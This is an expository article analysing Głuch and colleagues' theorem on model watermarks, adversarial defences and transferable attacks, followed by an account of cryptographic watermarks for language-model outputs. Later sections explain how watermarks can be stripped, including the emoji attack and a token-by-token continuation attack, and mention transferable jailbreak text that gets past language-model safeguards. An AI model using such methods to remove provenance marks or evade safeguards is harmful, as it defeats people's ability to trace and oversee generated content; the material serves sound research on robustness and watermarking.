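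The final version draws the task at random from a known distribution, and the parties must choose their circuits before they know the task. A circuit with one labelling built in is then useless on most tasks. This makes the rule about short descriptions unnecessary and allows the simpler count of all circuits.

If S = 10^26, then √S is 10^13 and log S is about 86, using logarithms to base 2. Ignoring constants, the weaker party has about 10^13/86 ≈ 10^11 gates in the final version and 2^√86, or about 600, in the first. For the first version to cover opponents with 10^11 gates, T would have to be about 10^402.

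Restoring the constants changes both figures. With η = 1/256 and the count of circuits above, a strategy that fits into 10^26 gates can beat opponents of about 8 billion gates. In the first version's formal theorem, the exponent is smaller by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The weaker party then has fewer than two gates until T reaches 2^(2^40), a number with about 330 billion digits, so that theorem is vacuous at any budget a real party could have.

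The limit on the opponent's size also restricts the classifier f. The proof uses copiers who return f(x), so an opponent of size s must be able to run f on the entire batch. If s is 10^11 gates and the batch has 1,000 queries, f can use at most 10^8 gates per query.

### Budgets that do not match

The informal theorem requires a learner of size S, but the formal one requires a learner of size O(√S/log S). The two statements differ in the same way in the first version, with T and t in place of S and √S/log S. The discrepancy comes from the proof that the defence works, because both parts of it use an Alice who trains an honest classifier before choosing her batch. She must be one of the players in the game, so her learner must fit within s gates.

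If learning a task takes 10^11 gates, the informal statement applies from S = 10^11, where the weaker party would have only about 9,000 gates, but the formal statement applies only from about S = 10^26. So in the theorem that Głuch and colleagues prove, the learning time is close to the weaker party's budget, and the stronger party has slightly more than the square of that budget.

This also weakens the watermark as evidence of theft. In the informal version, an honest competitor needs about S gates to train a model, while a copier has far fewer. In the formal version, training an accurate model takes about as many gates as a copier may have. In October 2024 the two limits were identical. Unremovability applies to every circuit within the limit, even one that doesn't use f. A competitor who trained a model with as few gates as possible could therefore fail the test just as a thief would,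 because uniqueness requires only that some circuit of size S passes.

The transferable attack has a different problem. By definition, a transferable attack with S on both sides must make every circuit of size S err, and it must be undetectable to every such circuit. If uniqueness fails, the errors follow, because the definition of a watermark sets uniqueness at size S. (The final version of the proof covers only circuits below √S/log S at this step, which is not enough.) But the undetectability comes from Alice's strategy in the game, which is known to be undetectable only to circuits of size s.

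At S = 10^26, the argument shows that every defender with up to 10^26 gates errs on Alice's queries with the stated probability. Its proof that defenders can't reliably recognise those queries covers only defenders with fewer than about 10^11 gates. A defender with 10^20 gates might therefore be unable to answer the queries correctly but still able to recognise them.

The theorem still holds if we weaken its third option accordingly, but that option then implies less. A full transferable attack would show that no defender of size S is safe against attackers of size S, because such a defender could neither answer the queries nor flag them. This no longer follows if the defender can flag them.

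### Weak probabilities and missing input lengths

The guarantees hold with probabilities far from those that cryptographers usually require.

| Scheme | What the October 2024 version guarantees |
|---|---|
| Watermark | The classifier is accurate with probability at least 10/24. Some circuit of size S answers well with probability at least 21/24, and no copier does so with probability above 19/24. |
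| Adversarial defence | The classifier is accurate with probability at least 47/48. Bob lets an ordinary batch through with probability at least 13/24, and an attack succeeds unnoticed with probability at most 11/24. |
| Transferable attack | Every defender answers badly with probability at least 3/24. |

A defence with these figures could raise the alarm on 11 of every 24 ordinary batches, so nobody would use it in practice. It's still better than guessing, because a defender who raised the alarm at random would let harmful batches through as often as ordinary ones, whereas this defence lets harmful batches through less often, with a gap of at least 2/24 between the two rates.

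Bob can't necessarily improve his guarantee of 13/24 by running his strategy several times on the same batch and taking a majority vote. The guarantee is an average over batches, so he may flag some ordinary batches nearly every time. The watermark has a similar problem. A copier may pass 19 tests in 24, and the circuit that represents an honest competitor may pass only 21. A few hundred independent tests could tell these rates apart, but the probabilities are averages over Alice's choice of classifier as well as her queries. She publishes only one classifier, and tests of that one may not show the same rates.

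Alice can fix the accuracy of her classifier f more easily, by testing it on fresh samples and starting again if its error is too high. This takes fewer than three attempts on average. Bob wins automatically whenever f is inaccurate, so discarding those cases can't raise his score, which remains at most 19/24.

The final version is also limited in how it treats input length. It defines a task as a family of tasks, one for each input length n, with a separate game for each. The proof doesn't connect these games, so the outcome might be a watermark at n = 100, a defence at n = 101 and a transferable attack at n = 102. Since every length has at least one of the three schemes, one scheme must exist for at least a third of all lengths. The theorem guarantees this but doesn't identify the lengths. At any fixed length, one of the three schemes still exists, but it may not be the one that exists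 for a third of all lengths.

### From an existence proof to a rule of thumb

The proof shows that a scheme exists but gives no practical way to find it. An exhaustive method would tabulate Bob's score for every pair of circuits and solve the resulting game. Even with circuits of only 100 gates, each side could have up to 10^448 of them, so this is infeasible. For the same reason, the theorem gives no test for which of the three outcomes a particular task has.

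Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing the circuits with neural networks and using algorithms that solve large games by examining only part of the game at each step. If this worked, it would reveal the outcome for a task and produce the corresponding scheme. The theorem's guarantee wouldn't carry over automatically, because it depends on comparing each strategy with every circuit of size s. A search over networks would show only that a strategy beats the opponents tried in the search, and an attacker could still use a method that the search missed. Computing the score also requires correct labels for Alice's queries, which may be unlike anything in the labelled data.

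They also draw a rule of thumb from the quadratic gap, that a defender facing an attacker with time T should plan to use about T². The theorem supports a limited form of this. If a task has a defence at the relevant budget, and T is at least about the time needed to learn the task, then some circuit somewhat larger than T² achieves the modest probabilities above. For T = 10^11, T² is 10^22, but the logarithmic factors bring the theorem's budget close to 10^26.

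The rule doesn't guarantee that T² computation will protect a given model. The task may have a watermark or a transferable attack and no defence, and a defender with enough computing power may still not know which circuit to build. When the outcome is a defence, T² is sufficient but not always necessary. For tasks of bounded VC dimension, Głuch and colleagues describe a defence of polynomial size that works against attackers with unlimited time.

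T² also reflects storage more than computing time. Most of the gates in Bob's mixed strategy store the list of circuits from which he chooses, and for each batch he picks one circuit and needs only its answer. A computer that kept the list in memory could look up that circuit and run it in roughly T steps, up to logarithmic factors. T² doesn't include the work of finding the list, which is unknown and possibly enormous.

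## Which tasks give which outcome, and whether ordinary tasks hide cryptography

Głuch and colleagues constructed an example task for each of the theorem's three schemes. In the table, ε is the permitted error and d is a VC dimension.

| Task | Scheme | Alice's budget | Bob's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines on a circle, with half the data encrypted | Transferable attack | About 1/ε | About 1/ε² |
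| Any task whose labelling comes from a class of VC dimension d | Adversarial defence | Unlimited | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Exactly d positives among 100d² points | Watermark | About d/ε | d/100 |

None of these tasks resembles image recognition. Whether ordinary tasks are more like those in the first row or the second depends largely on whether they contain something that works like encryption.

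### Computing on encrypted data

The transferable attack uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978, and Gentry built the first scheme in 2009. Such a scheme has a public key for encrypting, a secret key for decrypting, and an evaluation procedure that takes a circuit and encrypted inputs and returns an encryption of the circuit's output. Whoever runs the procedure learns neither the inputs nor the output.

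In a toy version, the secret key is 101. Encrypting a bit means adding a small even number and a multiple of 101 to it. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another is 1 + 4 + 404 = 409. Decrypting means dividing by 101 and reading an odd remainder as 1 and an even remainder as 0. The sum of the two encryptions, 1,123, leaves remainder 12, which decrypts to 0. Their product, 292,026, leaves remainder 35, which decrypts to 1. Adding encryptions therefore tests whether exactly one of the two bits is 1, and multiplying them computes AND. These two operations are enough to build any circuit.

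The remainders grow during the computation (7 and 5 became 35), and decryption becomes unreliable once they pass 101. Basic schemes like this therefore allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row. Gentry found a way around the limit, but the circle task doesn't need it because it takes only a few layers of gates. Schemes that handle a few layers can be based on the assumption that learning with errors is hard.

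### Lines on a circle

In the unencrypted version of the task, inputs are random points on a circle. A secret line through the centre divides the circle in two, and each point's label is the side it is on. A learner with K labelled points can place its own line between the nearest points with opposite labels, which gives an error of roughly 1/K.

In the full task, half of the examples look like this. The other half consist of an encrypted point and its encrypted label, and every input includes the public key. A model answers an encrypted query by running its classifier on the encrypted point without decrypting it, and any encryption of the correct label counts as correct. If the labels of encrypted points were plain bits, nobody without the secret key could predict them, and the task would be impossible to learn.

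Suppose the permitted error is 1%. Alice attacks as follows:

1. She spends about 100 steps learning a line from the clear examples, with an error of about 1%.
2. She picks random points from two short arcs around the ends of her line, which together cover about 1% of the circle, and encrypts them.
3. She mixes them with ordinary clear points in the usual proportions, so about half of the batch is encrypted.

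Bob uses his roughly 10,000 steps to learn a line with an error of about 0.1%. All his errors lie between his line and the true one, and therefore inside Alice's arcs. Since 0.1% of the circle is a tenth of the arcs, he errs on about 10% of the encrypted queries and 5% of the whole batch, which is above the 2% limit. In a batch of 1,600 queries, the size the formal version prescribes, he makes about 80 mistakes, and only 32 are allowed.

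Bob cannot recognise the attack, because the unencrypted queries are ordinary and an efficient observer cannot tell an encryption of a point near the line from an encryption of any other point.

The attack needs both unencrypted and encrypted examples. If all of them were unencrypted, Bob would notice that half of the batch bunches around two spots on the circle. If all of them were encrypted, Alice could still learn a line, but only in encrypted form, and she wouldn't know which points lie near it. Głuch and colleagues conclude that the unencrypted half is crucial for their construction. A different attack might do without it, because Alice could also choose the points under encryption, by evaluating a circuit that learns the line and outputs a point close to it. For this to go unnoticed, the circuit's outputs would have to look like fresh encryptions, which some schemes ensure but ordinary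 security does not.

The figures of 100 and 10,000 steps leave out constants. If Bob puts his line midway between the nearest clear points on either side of the boundary, his average error after K clear points is 1/(2K). That error reaches 0.1% after about 500 points, and his error on Alice's batch falls to 2% after about 1,250. Alice needs about 250 points to be fairly sure that her arcs contain the true boundary, so at a permitted error of 1% her advantage is only fivefold. Her advantage grows as the permitted error shrinks, and at 0.01% she needs about 25,000 points while he needs about 12.5 million.

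The formal theorem measures budgets in gates and gives Alice 1,000/ε^1.3 and Bob 1/(100ε²), so Alice's budget is smaller only if ε is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. One lemma in the proof also overstates Bob's difficulty. According to the lemma, his error exceeds 1/(2K) at least 97% of the time, but the midway rule keeps it below 1/(2K) about 63% of the time. Reducing Bob's budget by a constant factor should fix this.

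Głuch and colleagues describe transferable attacks as a "counterintuitive but necessary" third option. The circle task shows that such attacks exist for some learnable tasks, but it does not show that the theorem needs the third option. The theorem covers classification with a single correct label, whereas an encrypted query in the circle task has many correct answers because the same label has many encryptions.

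### A defence that rejects doubtful inputs

Bob can do much better when nothing is encrypted and the true labelling comes from a class of small VC dimension. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that faces arbitrary test inputs but may refuse to classify some of them. One of their examples is a filter for explicit images. Spammers often try to evade such filters with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over the picture, so a defence against tiny perturbations is of little use.

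The learner also has to see the test inputs as a batch. An attacker who finds a single misclassified image can send it thousands of times, and a filter that checks each image separately cannot detect the repetition.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all n training examples.
2. Look for another classifier c in the class that also fits all the training examples but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, not counting inputs already rejected.
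3. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that remains.

Suppose the true labelling is an interval on the number line. The positive training examples lie between 3 and 7, the nearest negative ones are at 1 and 9, and h labels everything from 3 to 7 positive. An attacker discovers that 8 is positive and sends it 1,000 times. The interval from 3 to 8 fits the training data as well as h but disagrees with h on all 1,000 inputs, so the learner rejects everything above 7 and up to 8.

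Few errors remain because the true labelling belongs to the class and fits the training data. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining inputs, the true labelling would qualify as c, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects genuine test inputs, which come from the same distribution.

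With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of errors and the share of genuine inputs rejected are each at most about √((2d/n)·log₂(2n)). For d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, this is about 2%. The guarantee holds with high probability for every batch at once, so it covers an attacker with unlimited time who has seen h and the training data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved that for some classes no method can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor. Halving these errors therefore takes about four times as much data, versus about twice as much in ordinary learning.

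An adversarial defence has to flag a whole batch instead of refusing single inputs. Głuch and colleagues therefore have Bob publish h, run the remaining steps on Alice's batch and raise the alarm if these steps reject more than 2ε/3 of it. With enough data, the steps reject at most ε/2 of an ordinary batch, which doesn't trigger the alarm. If Alice's batch doesn't trigger it either, h's errors on accepted inputs make up at most ε/2 of the batch, and its errors on rejected inputs at most 2ε/3. The total is less than 1.2ε, well within the 7ε that the definition of a defence allows. Each property holds with probability at least 1 − ε, which is far better than the 13/24 in the general theorem.

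The defence needs a lot of data. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, the formula requires about 20 million training examples and a batch of the same size, and more than 200,000 wrong answers in that batch could still go unflagged. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least about as large as its number of parameters. With a billion parameters, the same calculation gives about four quadrillion examples.

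Bob's running time depends on how quickly he can do step 2, which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues turn into a fitting problem. They repeat each training example n + 1 times with h's label, add each remaining test input once with the opposite of h's label, and look for the classifier with the fewest errors. Usually no classifier fits all of this data, and finding the best imperfect fit is NP-hard even for halfspaces. Głuch and colleagues assume that a polynomial-size circuit can find it. This is a substantial assumption, because the class of all polynomial-size programs also has polynomial VC dimension, and it includes the cryptographic functions that make other tasks hard.

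This defence works on the unencrypted task because lines on a circle have a VC dimension of only 2. When Alice's queries bunch around the boundary, some other line fits Bob's training data but disagrees with Bob's line on many of the queries. If the queries are encrypted, Bob can still compute whether two lines disagree, but the result is encrypted too, so he can't count the disagreements.

### A watermark made of hidden positives

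The watermark example has 100d² equally likely inputs, and exactly d of them, chosen at random, are positive. The proof requires ε to be above 10,000/d, so let d be a million and ε be 2%. There are then 10^14 inputs, and one in 100 million is positive.

Alice draws about ten billion labelled examples, including about 100 positives. She sets aside 50 of the positives and trains a classifier f that labels them negative but fits all her other examples. The classifier's error is very low, because 50 points out of 10^14 hardly affect it. She then tosses a coin and sends Bob either the 50 positives she set aside or 50 ordinary inputs.

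The copier has d/100 = 10,000 gates, so it can use at most 10,000 examples, which almost certainly include none of the points in the batch. Positives are so rare that an ordinary batch is nearly always entirely negative, and f labels both kinds of batch entirely negative. To answer well, the copier would have to contradict f on the marked points and agree with it on ordinary ones, which means telling two sets of random-looking points apart. Always repeating f's answers succeeds about half the time, and the proof shows that no copier of this size succeeds more than 56% of the time.

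One objection is that a copier with so few resources could not have trained a model anyway, so the watermark only stops people who pose little threat. The reply is that only people who cannot train a model need to copy one. This is reasonable, although a company that could afford to train a model might still copy one to save money.

However, the example does not quite fit this reply. A classifier that labels everything negative is wrong on only one input in 100 million, so even the weakest copier can meet the 2% limit without copying or learning anything. The copier cannot find the positives, but they are so rare that missing them barely affects the error as defined.

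A more serious problem is that Alice's test would flag honest competitors as well as thieves. The uniqueness proof is about a competitor who trains on roughly as many examples as Alice, and it assumes the marked points are a random selection of inputs, on which a good model seldom errs. But every marked point is positive. The competitor's ten billion examples cover one input in 10,000, so they almost certainly include none of the 50 marked points, and the competitor has no reason to label those positive. Nobody with a similar amount of data could answer both kinds of batch well much more than half the time.

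Without uniqueness, the scheme behaves like a transferable attack, because even people with Alice's budget fail on the marked points and notice nothing odd about them. This is consistent with the rejection defence because that defence requires much larger batches.

### From a transferable attack to cryptography

An EFID pair is a pair of distributions that are efficiently samplable, statistically far apart and computationally indistinguishable. The output of a pseudorandom generator and a truly random string form one such pair. Goldreich proved in 1990 that EFID pairs exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do, so anyone who finds a pair can build encryption from it.

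Głuch and colleagues derive an EFID pair from any transferable attack, provided that Bob's budget is at least as large as Alice's and a learner within Alice's budget can reach error ε. The first distribution in the pair is over batches of q ordinary inputs, and the second is over the batches Alice sends.

Both are easy to sample, because one only has to draw inputs or run Alice's attack. They are hard to tell apart for anyone within Bob's budget, because a transferable attack is undetectable by definition. It remains to show that they are far apart. For this it is enough to describe a single test that separates them, however impractical the test may be:

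1. Train a classifier f with the learner.
2. Use f to answer the batch.
3. Compare the answers with the correct labels, and guess that the batch is Alice's if more than 2ε of them are wrong.

An accurate f rarely makes that many mistakes on ordinary batches, but it usually does on Alice's, because the learner fits within Bob's budget and her attack works against anyone within that budget. If f is accurate with probability p and the attack succeeds with probability c, the probability that the test outputs "Alice" is higher on her batches than on ordinary ones by at least about p + c − 1. In the circle task, p and c are both about 0.9, so the difference is at least about 0.8. Bob cannot use this test because he doesn't have the correct labels for Alice's queries.

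The resulting cryptography may be weak. Cryptographers normally want pairs of distributions that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell apart, but this pair only has to resist circuits within Bob's fixed budget. If that budget equals Alice's, an observer with a few times as many gates might easily tell the two distributions apart.

A transferable attack must also be considerably stronger than the one in the main theorem to imply cryptography. The main theorem guarantees only c = 3/24, so p + c − 1 is about 0.1 even if the learner almost always succeeds. The final definition lets an observer's answers on the two distributions differ in frequency by up to 19/48, or about 0.4. Two distributions with a distance of 0.2 would therefore satisfy both conditions, even against observers with unlimited time.

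The distributions may also not be easy to sample for every task. Alice begins by drawing labelled examples of the task. For the encrypted circle, a short program can pick a line and a key and generate as many as she needs. If the inputs are scans of hospital patients, there may be no such program, and the distributions are easy to sample only for someone with access to the patients. The win-win theorem on robust classifiers has a similar condition.

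In the case of the hidden positives, a batch of marked points looks ordinary to anyone who has seen few examples, no matter how long they compute, because the positives are a random set they know almost nothing about. A test with access to the correct labels would recognise the batch at once. This looks like an EFID pair, but the task contains no encryption or hard problem, and the batch goes undetected only because samples are scarce.

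### The conjecture that safety-critical tasks are defensible

In the October 2024 version of their paper, Głuch and colleagues conjecture that a defence will eventually exist for the classification tasks that arise in safety-critical settings. They call this belief contrarian, given how many defences attackers have broken over the years, and offer three reasons for it:

- By their theorem, a task without a defence must have a watermark or a transferable attack.
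- In security-critical uses, a watermark should resist copiers almost as strong as the owner. They believe that such a watermark would imply cryptography, as a transferable attack does, because in both cases strong opponents fail to answer Alice's queries.
- They suspect that tasks that imply cryptography are rare in practice.

The reasoning about watermarks has a gap. The paper does not prove that watermarks against strong copiers imply cryptography. Even if it did, when a task has no defence, the theorem guarantees only a watermark against much weaker copiers, whose time limit is roughly the square root of the owner's. A task could have such a watermark but no defence and no hidden cryptography. Nobody would want to rely on that watermark, but it would satisfy the theorem, and the conjecture would fail for that task.

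The appeal to cryptography also depends on the attacker having no more computing power than the defender. An attacker with more computing power can produce inputs that look random to the defender without relying on any problem being hard to solve. Suppose the attacker stores a list of 75 million random strings of 100 bits each. A counting argument like the one behind the short lists of strategies in the main theorem shows that, for some list of this length, no circuit of 1,000 gates can usefully distinguish its entries from fresh random strings, even though the list contains only a minute fraction of all 100-bit strings. Storing the list takes far more than 1,000 gates, but the argument doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

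The attacks in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* defeat all defenders that have much less computing power than the attacker. Finding no cryptography in a task is therefore little reassurance to a hospital or small company whose attackers have far more computing power.

The suspicion that cryptographic tasks are rare is easier to accept for classification. The attack on the circle task works because the model has to answer correctly about the contents of encrypted inputs and can do so without decrypting them. A classifier for medical scans or traffic signs never has to do this. Some ordinary data, such as network traffic and software files, does include encrypted material, but its presence alone is not enough for the attack to work. A natural task could still contain a hard problem that nobody put there, but so far nobody has shown this for a task of practical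 importance.

Some evidence on detection favours the conjecture. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version of their method on handwritten letters. In one experiment, an attacker found letters that the classifier got wrong and repeated them many times in the test set. In another, the classifier was trained on lower-case letters and the test set also included capitals. The method was highly accurate on the inputs it accepted, and most of those it rejected were adversarial or capital letters. They present this as a proof of concept, and an attacker who knew the method might have chosen less obvious inputs than repeated letters.

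Other detectors have a poor record. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all of them, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues note. This counts against the conjecture, since a defence in the theorem has to detect attacks. But the failure of ten particular methods does not refute the conjecture, which concerns whether any defence exists.

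### Attacks that transfer between real models

In everyday usage, an attack transfers if an input designed to fool one model also fools another. For example, Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that the same attack text could get past the safeguards of several language models. If such attacks also transferred in the theorem's sense, they would be evidence that ordinary tasks are computationally hard.

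Głuch and colleagues explore this idea in the final version of their paper (2025), using the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a proposal by Huh and colleagues (2024) that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. If that is right, errors should transfer more easily between larger models. Głuch and colleagues suggest that more transfer might be a sign that the tasks these models solve are becoming harder, but they leave making the connection precise to future work.

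A simpler explanation for transfer is that models with similar designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes. An attack that exploits a shared mistake fools all of them, even if a different model could answer correctly. A transferable attack in the theorem's sense would also fool that different model, provided the model runs within the defender's time limit. The attack would also look like ordinary data, unlike long strings of odd characters added to a prompt.

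Evidence from watermarked images fits the simpler explanation. Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024) studied attackers who know nothing about the watermarking model in *The Efficacy of Transfer-based No-box Attacks on Image Watermarking*. Such an attacker trains substitute models, learns how to remove the watermark from their images, and tries the same changes on the target's images. Wu and Chandrasekaran found that earlier successes depended on impractical assumptions, such as substitutes with the same architecture and training configuration as the target. Evading a watermark detector is a different task from fooling an image classifier, but this dependence on similar models suggests that transfer there comes from shared design rather than from a problem that is hard for everyone.

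Most attacks on photographs make changes so small that people still recognise what the picture shows. Some process can therefore answer these queries correctly, whereas an encrypted query could not be answered without the key. This suggests that the models have missed something that can be learned, as the conjecture would predict. The evidence is not conclusive, because a transferable attack only has to defeat defenders within a stated budget. Human vision is the product of a long evolution and a lifetime of learning, and learning what the models missed might take more computing power or data than defenders have.

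## Watermarks on generated content that are secure against bounded attackers

The watermarks in Głuch and colleagues' theorem are placed on a model and are secure only against copiers with much less computing power than the owner. Cryptographers have proved stronger guarantees for watermarks on a model's outputs. Since 2023 they have designed watermarks for text and images that no polynomial-time observer can detect without a key, under assumptions similar to those behind ordinary encryption. They have also proved that some of these watermarks survive tampering.

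Outputs are easier to watermark because a generative model makes random choices. The owner can replace the random numbers with ones that only look random, and a key holder can later detect their traces in the output.

### What each attacker may do

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. A watermarking scheme consists of a program that generates keys, a version of the model that uses a key as it writes, and a detector. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defined undetectability for such schemes. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) added unforgeability.

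| Property | What the attacker may use | Time limit | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectability | Responses to any prompts, from the original model and from a second model that may be watermarked | Polynomial | Works out whether the second model is watermarked, noticeably more often than by guessing |
| Soundness | Nothing that depends on the key | None | Produces a text that the detector flags |
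| Robustness | Watermarked responses to any prompts, and the detector | Polynomial | Alters a response within the permitted limits so that the detector misses it |
| Unforgeability | Watermarked responses to any prompts, and the detector | Polynomial | Produces a text that the detector flags although it is far from every response received |

Attackers can choose each prompt after seeing the answers to earlier ones, and the time limit also caps the number of prompts. They have the detection key if it is public, but if it is secret, they can only submit texts to the detector and see the results.

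Undetectability also protects quality, because any efficient test showing that watermarked text was worse would reveal the watermark. Soundness protects people who write without any knowledge of the key, but a company also needs unforgeability to prevent someone from studying its outputs and transferring its watermark to harmful text.

Definitions of robustness vary more than the others. The weakest requires the watermark to survive only random errors, and the strongest requires it to survive an attacker who has unlimited time and knows the secret key. All of them limit how much of the text may change, so none covers an attacker who rewrites all of it.

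### Trying every key

Undetectability is impossible against an observer with unlimited time, who can try every key. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the detector, given the right key, flags nearly every watermarked response. The observer collects 400 responses from the original model and 400 from the suspect one, then runs the detector on all of them with each of the 2^128 possible keys. If the suspect model is watermarked, the right key flags nearly all of its responses and almost none of the original's. If it is not watermarked, both sets come from the same distribution, and there is less than a one in 75,000 chance that any key flags a share of the suspect model's responses more than 50 percentage points higher than the share it flags of the original's.

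Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that this works against every sound scheme that marks a noticeable share of responses. The number of responses needed grows polynomially with the length of the key, while the computing time grows exponentially. The exception is a scheme whose key is longer than all the text the observer will see, because the owner can then use each random number once and hide the watermark perfectly.

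A second limit is that an undetectable scheme must leave predictable responses unmarked. The empirical entropy of a response is −log₂ of the probability that the model would give it, so a response with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. At most 2^t responses to a prompt (about a million for t = 20) have t bits or fewer. With about 2^t queries, up to a polynomial factor, an observer can estimate how often each of these responses occurs and notice if a watermark has changed the frequencies.

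### Marking text without changing its distribution

The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir treats text as a sequence of bits. GPT-4 had 100,277 possible tokens, so 17 bits are enough to represent each one. In a simplified version for a single response, the model and the detector share a secret list of random numbers u₁, u₂, … between 0 and 1. If the original model would write 1 as bit j with probability p, the watermarked model writes 1 when u_j ≤ p and 0 otherwise. It therefore writes 1 with probability exactly p, so the text looks ordinary to anyone without the list.

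The detector gives each bit a score, ln(1/u_j) for a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u_j)) for a 0. The average score is 1 in unrelated text. In watermarked text it is higher, because 1s tend to occur where u_j is small. The average is about 1.69 when p is 0.5, about 1.33 when p is 0.9, and still 1 when p is 1. The detector can compute the scores without knowing the prompt or the probabilities.

Reusing the list for a second response would create visible correlations between the two. The full scheme therefore derives a new list from the opening of each response, with a security parameter λ:

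1. Write the first bits in the ordinary way until their empirical entropy reaches λ. Call this opening r.
2. For each later bit j, compute u_j = F(r, j), where F is a pseudorandom function with a secret key.
3. Write 1 if u_j ≤ p and 0 otherwise.
4. To check a text, try every possible opening as r and add up the scores of the m bits that follow. Flag the text if any total exceeds m + λ√m.

The opening of a new response matches that of a given earlier response with probability at most 2^(−λ), even if an observer keeps repeating the same prompt. The numbers u_j therefore look freshly random in each response, and the watermark is undetectable if one-way functions exist. The detector flags an unrelated text of L bits with probability at most L·(4/5)^λ, which is about four in a billion for λ = 128 and L = 10,000.

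The theorem guarantees detection once a response has about 5.8·λ√L bits of empirical entropy. For the same λ and L, this is about 74,000 bits, but a 10,000-bit response has at most 10,000 on average, so the guarantee is useless at that length. A detection threshold of m + √(λm) would lower the requirement to about 3,500 bits. The paper's own tail bound shows that this threshold gives the same protection against false alarms when m is at least λ.

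A second version uses each marked block as the opening for the next one, so the detector can work from any unbroken excerpt with enough entropy. Neither version is guaranteed to survive scattered changes. In the "emoji attack", the user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. Deleting them changes the openings and positions from which the model computed its numbers.

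Christ, Gunn and Zamir also found an attack on every undetectable watermark that works if the user can make the model continue a given text. The user asks for one token, adds it to the text, and starts a new request for the next. Each first token must have almost exactly the same distribution as in the original model, since otherwise an observer could detect the watermark by sampling many first tokens. The assembled text therefore has no watermark. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, generating 8,000 tokens this way would have cost about $960 instead of $0.48.

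### Codewords that look random

In schemes that compute each bit from the ℓ bits before it, a smaller ℓ makes the watermark more robust but less secret. One altered bit disturbs every relation that includes it, so the watermark survives only if errors are much rarer than one in ℓ. But observers can see the same ℓ bits recur after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples, so a small ℓ weakens secrecy. With ℓ = 40, a repeat takes only about a million samples, and the scheme already fails if one bit in 40 is wrong.

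Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, avoided this conflict with a pseudorandom code. Such a code adds structure that lets a key holder recognise damaged codewords, but to every polynomial-time observer without the key the codewords look like random strings. Their construction works as follows:

1. Choose k secret checks, each a small set of t positions out of n.
2. Build a linear code whose codewords all have an even number of 1s at the positions of each check.
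3. For each response, pick a random codeword, flip some of its bits at random, and combine the result with a fixed random string called a pad.
4. Use the outcome as the seed for the model's random choices.

The model writes each bit so that it tends to match the corresponding seed bit. Suppose the probability of a 1 should be 0.9. The model always writes 1 when the seed bit is 1, and writes 1 with probability 0.8 when the seed bit is 0. Averaged over a random seed, the probability of a 1 is still 0.9, and the written bit matches the seed bit 60% of the time. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the model copies the seed bit.

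### Detection after errors

To look for a watermark, the key holder removes the pad and counts how many checks fail. Suppose one check covers positions 2, 5 and 7, where the codeword has 1, 0 and 1. The check passes because the number of 1s is even. If someone flips position 5, there are three 1s and the check fails. Flipping another of the three positions makes it pass again.

If a fraction q of all bits are wrong, a check on t positions fails with probability

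(1 − (1 − 2q)^t)/2.

In unrelated text, each check fails half the time. Christ and Gunn's detector flags a text if fewer than (1/2 − k^(−1/4))·k of the k checks fail. With 10,000 checks, the cut-off is 4,000. Unrelated text fails about 5,000 checks, with a standard deviation of 50, so a false alarm is extremely unlikely. The table shows what happens to watermarked text when each check covers three positions.

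| Wrong bits | Expected number of failed checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Detected |
| 10% | 2,440 | Detected |
| 20% | 3,920 | Usually detected |
| 25% | 4,375 | Missed |

Bits can be wrong because of the noise added to the codeword, the model's departures from the seed, or later edits. If noise and edits each flip 5% of bits independently, 9.5% end up wrong, because some bits flip twice and return to their correct values.

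Larger checks are harder for an observer to guess but more likely to fail when some bits are wrong. With ten positions per check and 10% of bits wrong, about 4,460 checks fail and the detector misses the watermark. Christ and Gunn therefore make t, the number of positions per check, proportional to log n. There are then too many possible checks to search in polynomial time, but the key holder can still detect the difference in the number of failures.

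Deletions are harder to handle because they shift every later bit. To make the code robust to them, Christ and Gunn replace each bit of the codeword with a long block of random bits whose majority is that bit. Random deletions move the block boundaries a little, but the majorities usually stay the same.

### Which assumptions hide the checks

A codeword is a random combination of a few basic strings with noise added, so each of its bits is a noisy parity of the random choices that determined the combination. Assuming that learning parity with noise is hard, codewords look random even to someone who knows the basic strings.

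The basic strings must not reveal the checks either, and Christ and Gunn have two ways to ensure this. One is to make a further assumption, called planted XOR, that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random linear code from one with a single hidden sparse check. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that this assumption is false for the parameters in their first version, but they changed the parameters and the results still held.

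The other way is to use only about (log n)² basic strings, few enough that they are almost perfectly random despite the checks. The secret in the parity problem then has g = (log n)² bits, up to a constant factor, so an attacker running in time polynomial in n can take 2^(O(√g)) steps. This approach therefore assumes that learning parity with noise is hard even for algorithms with that much time, which is a stronger assumption than hardness for time polynomial in g.

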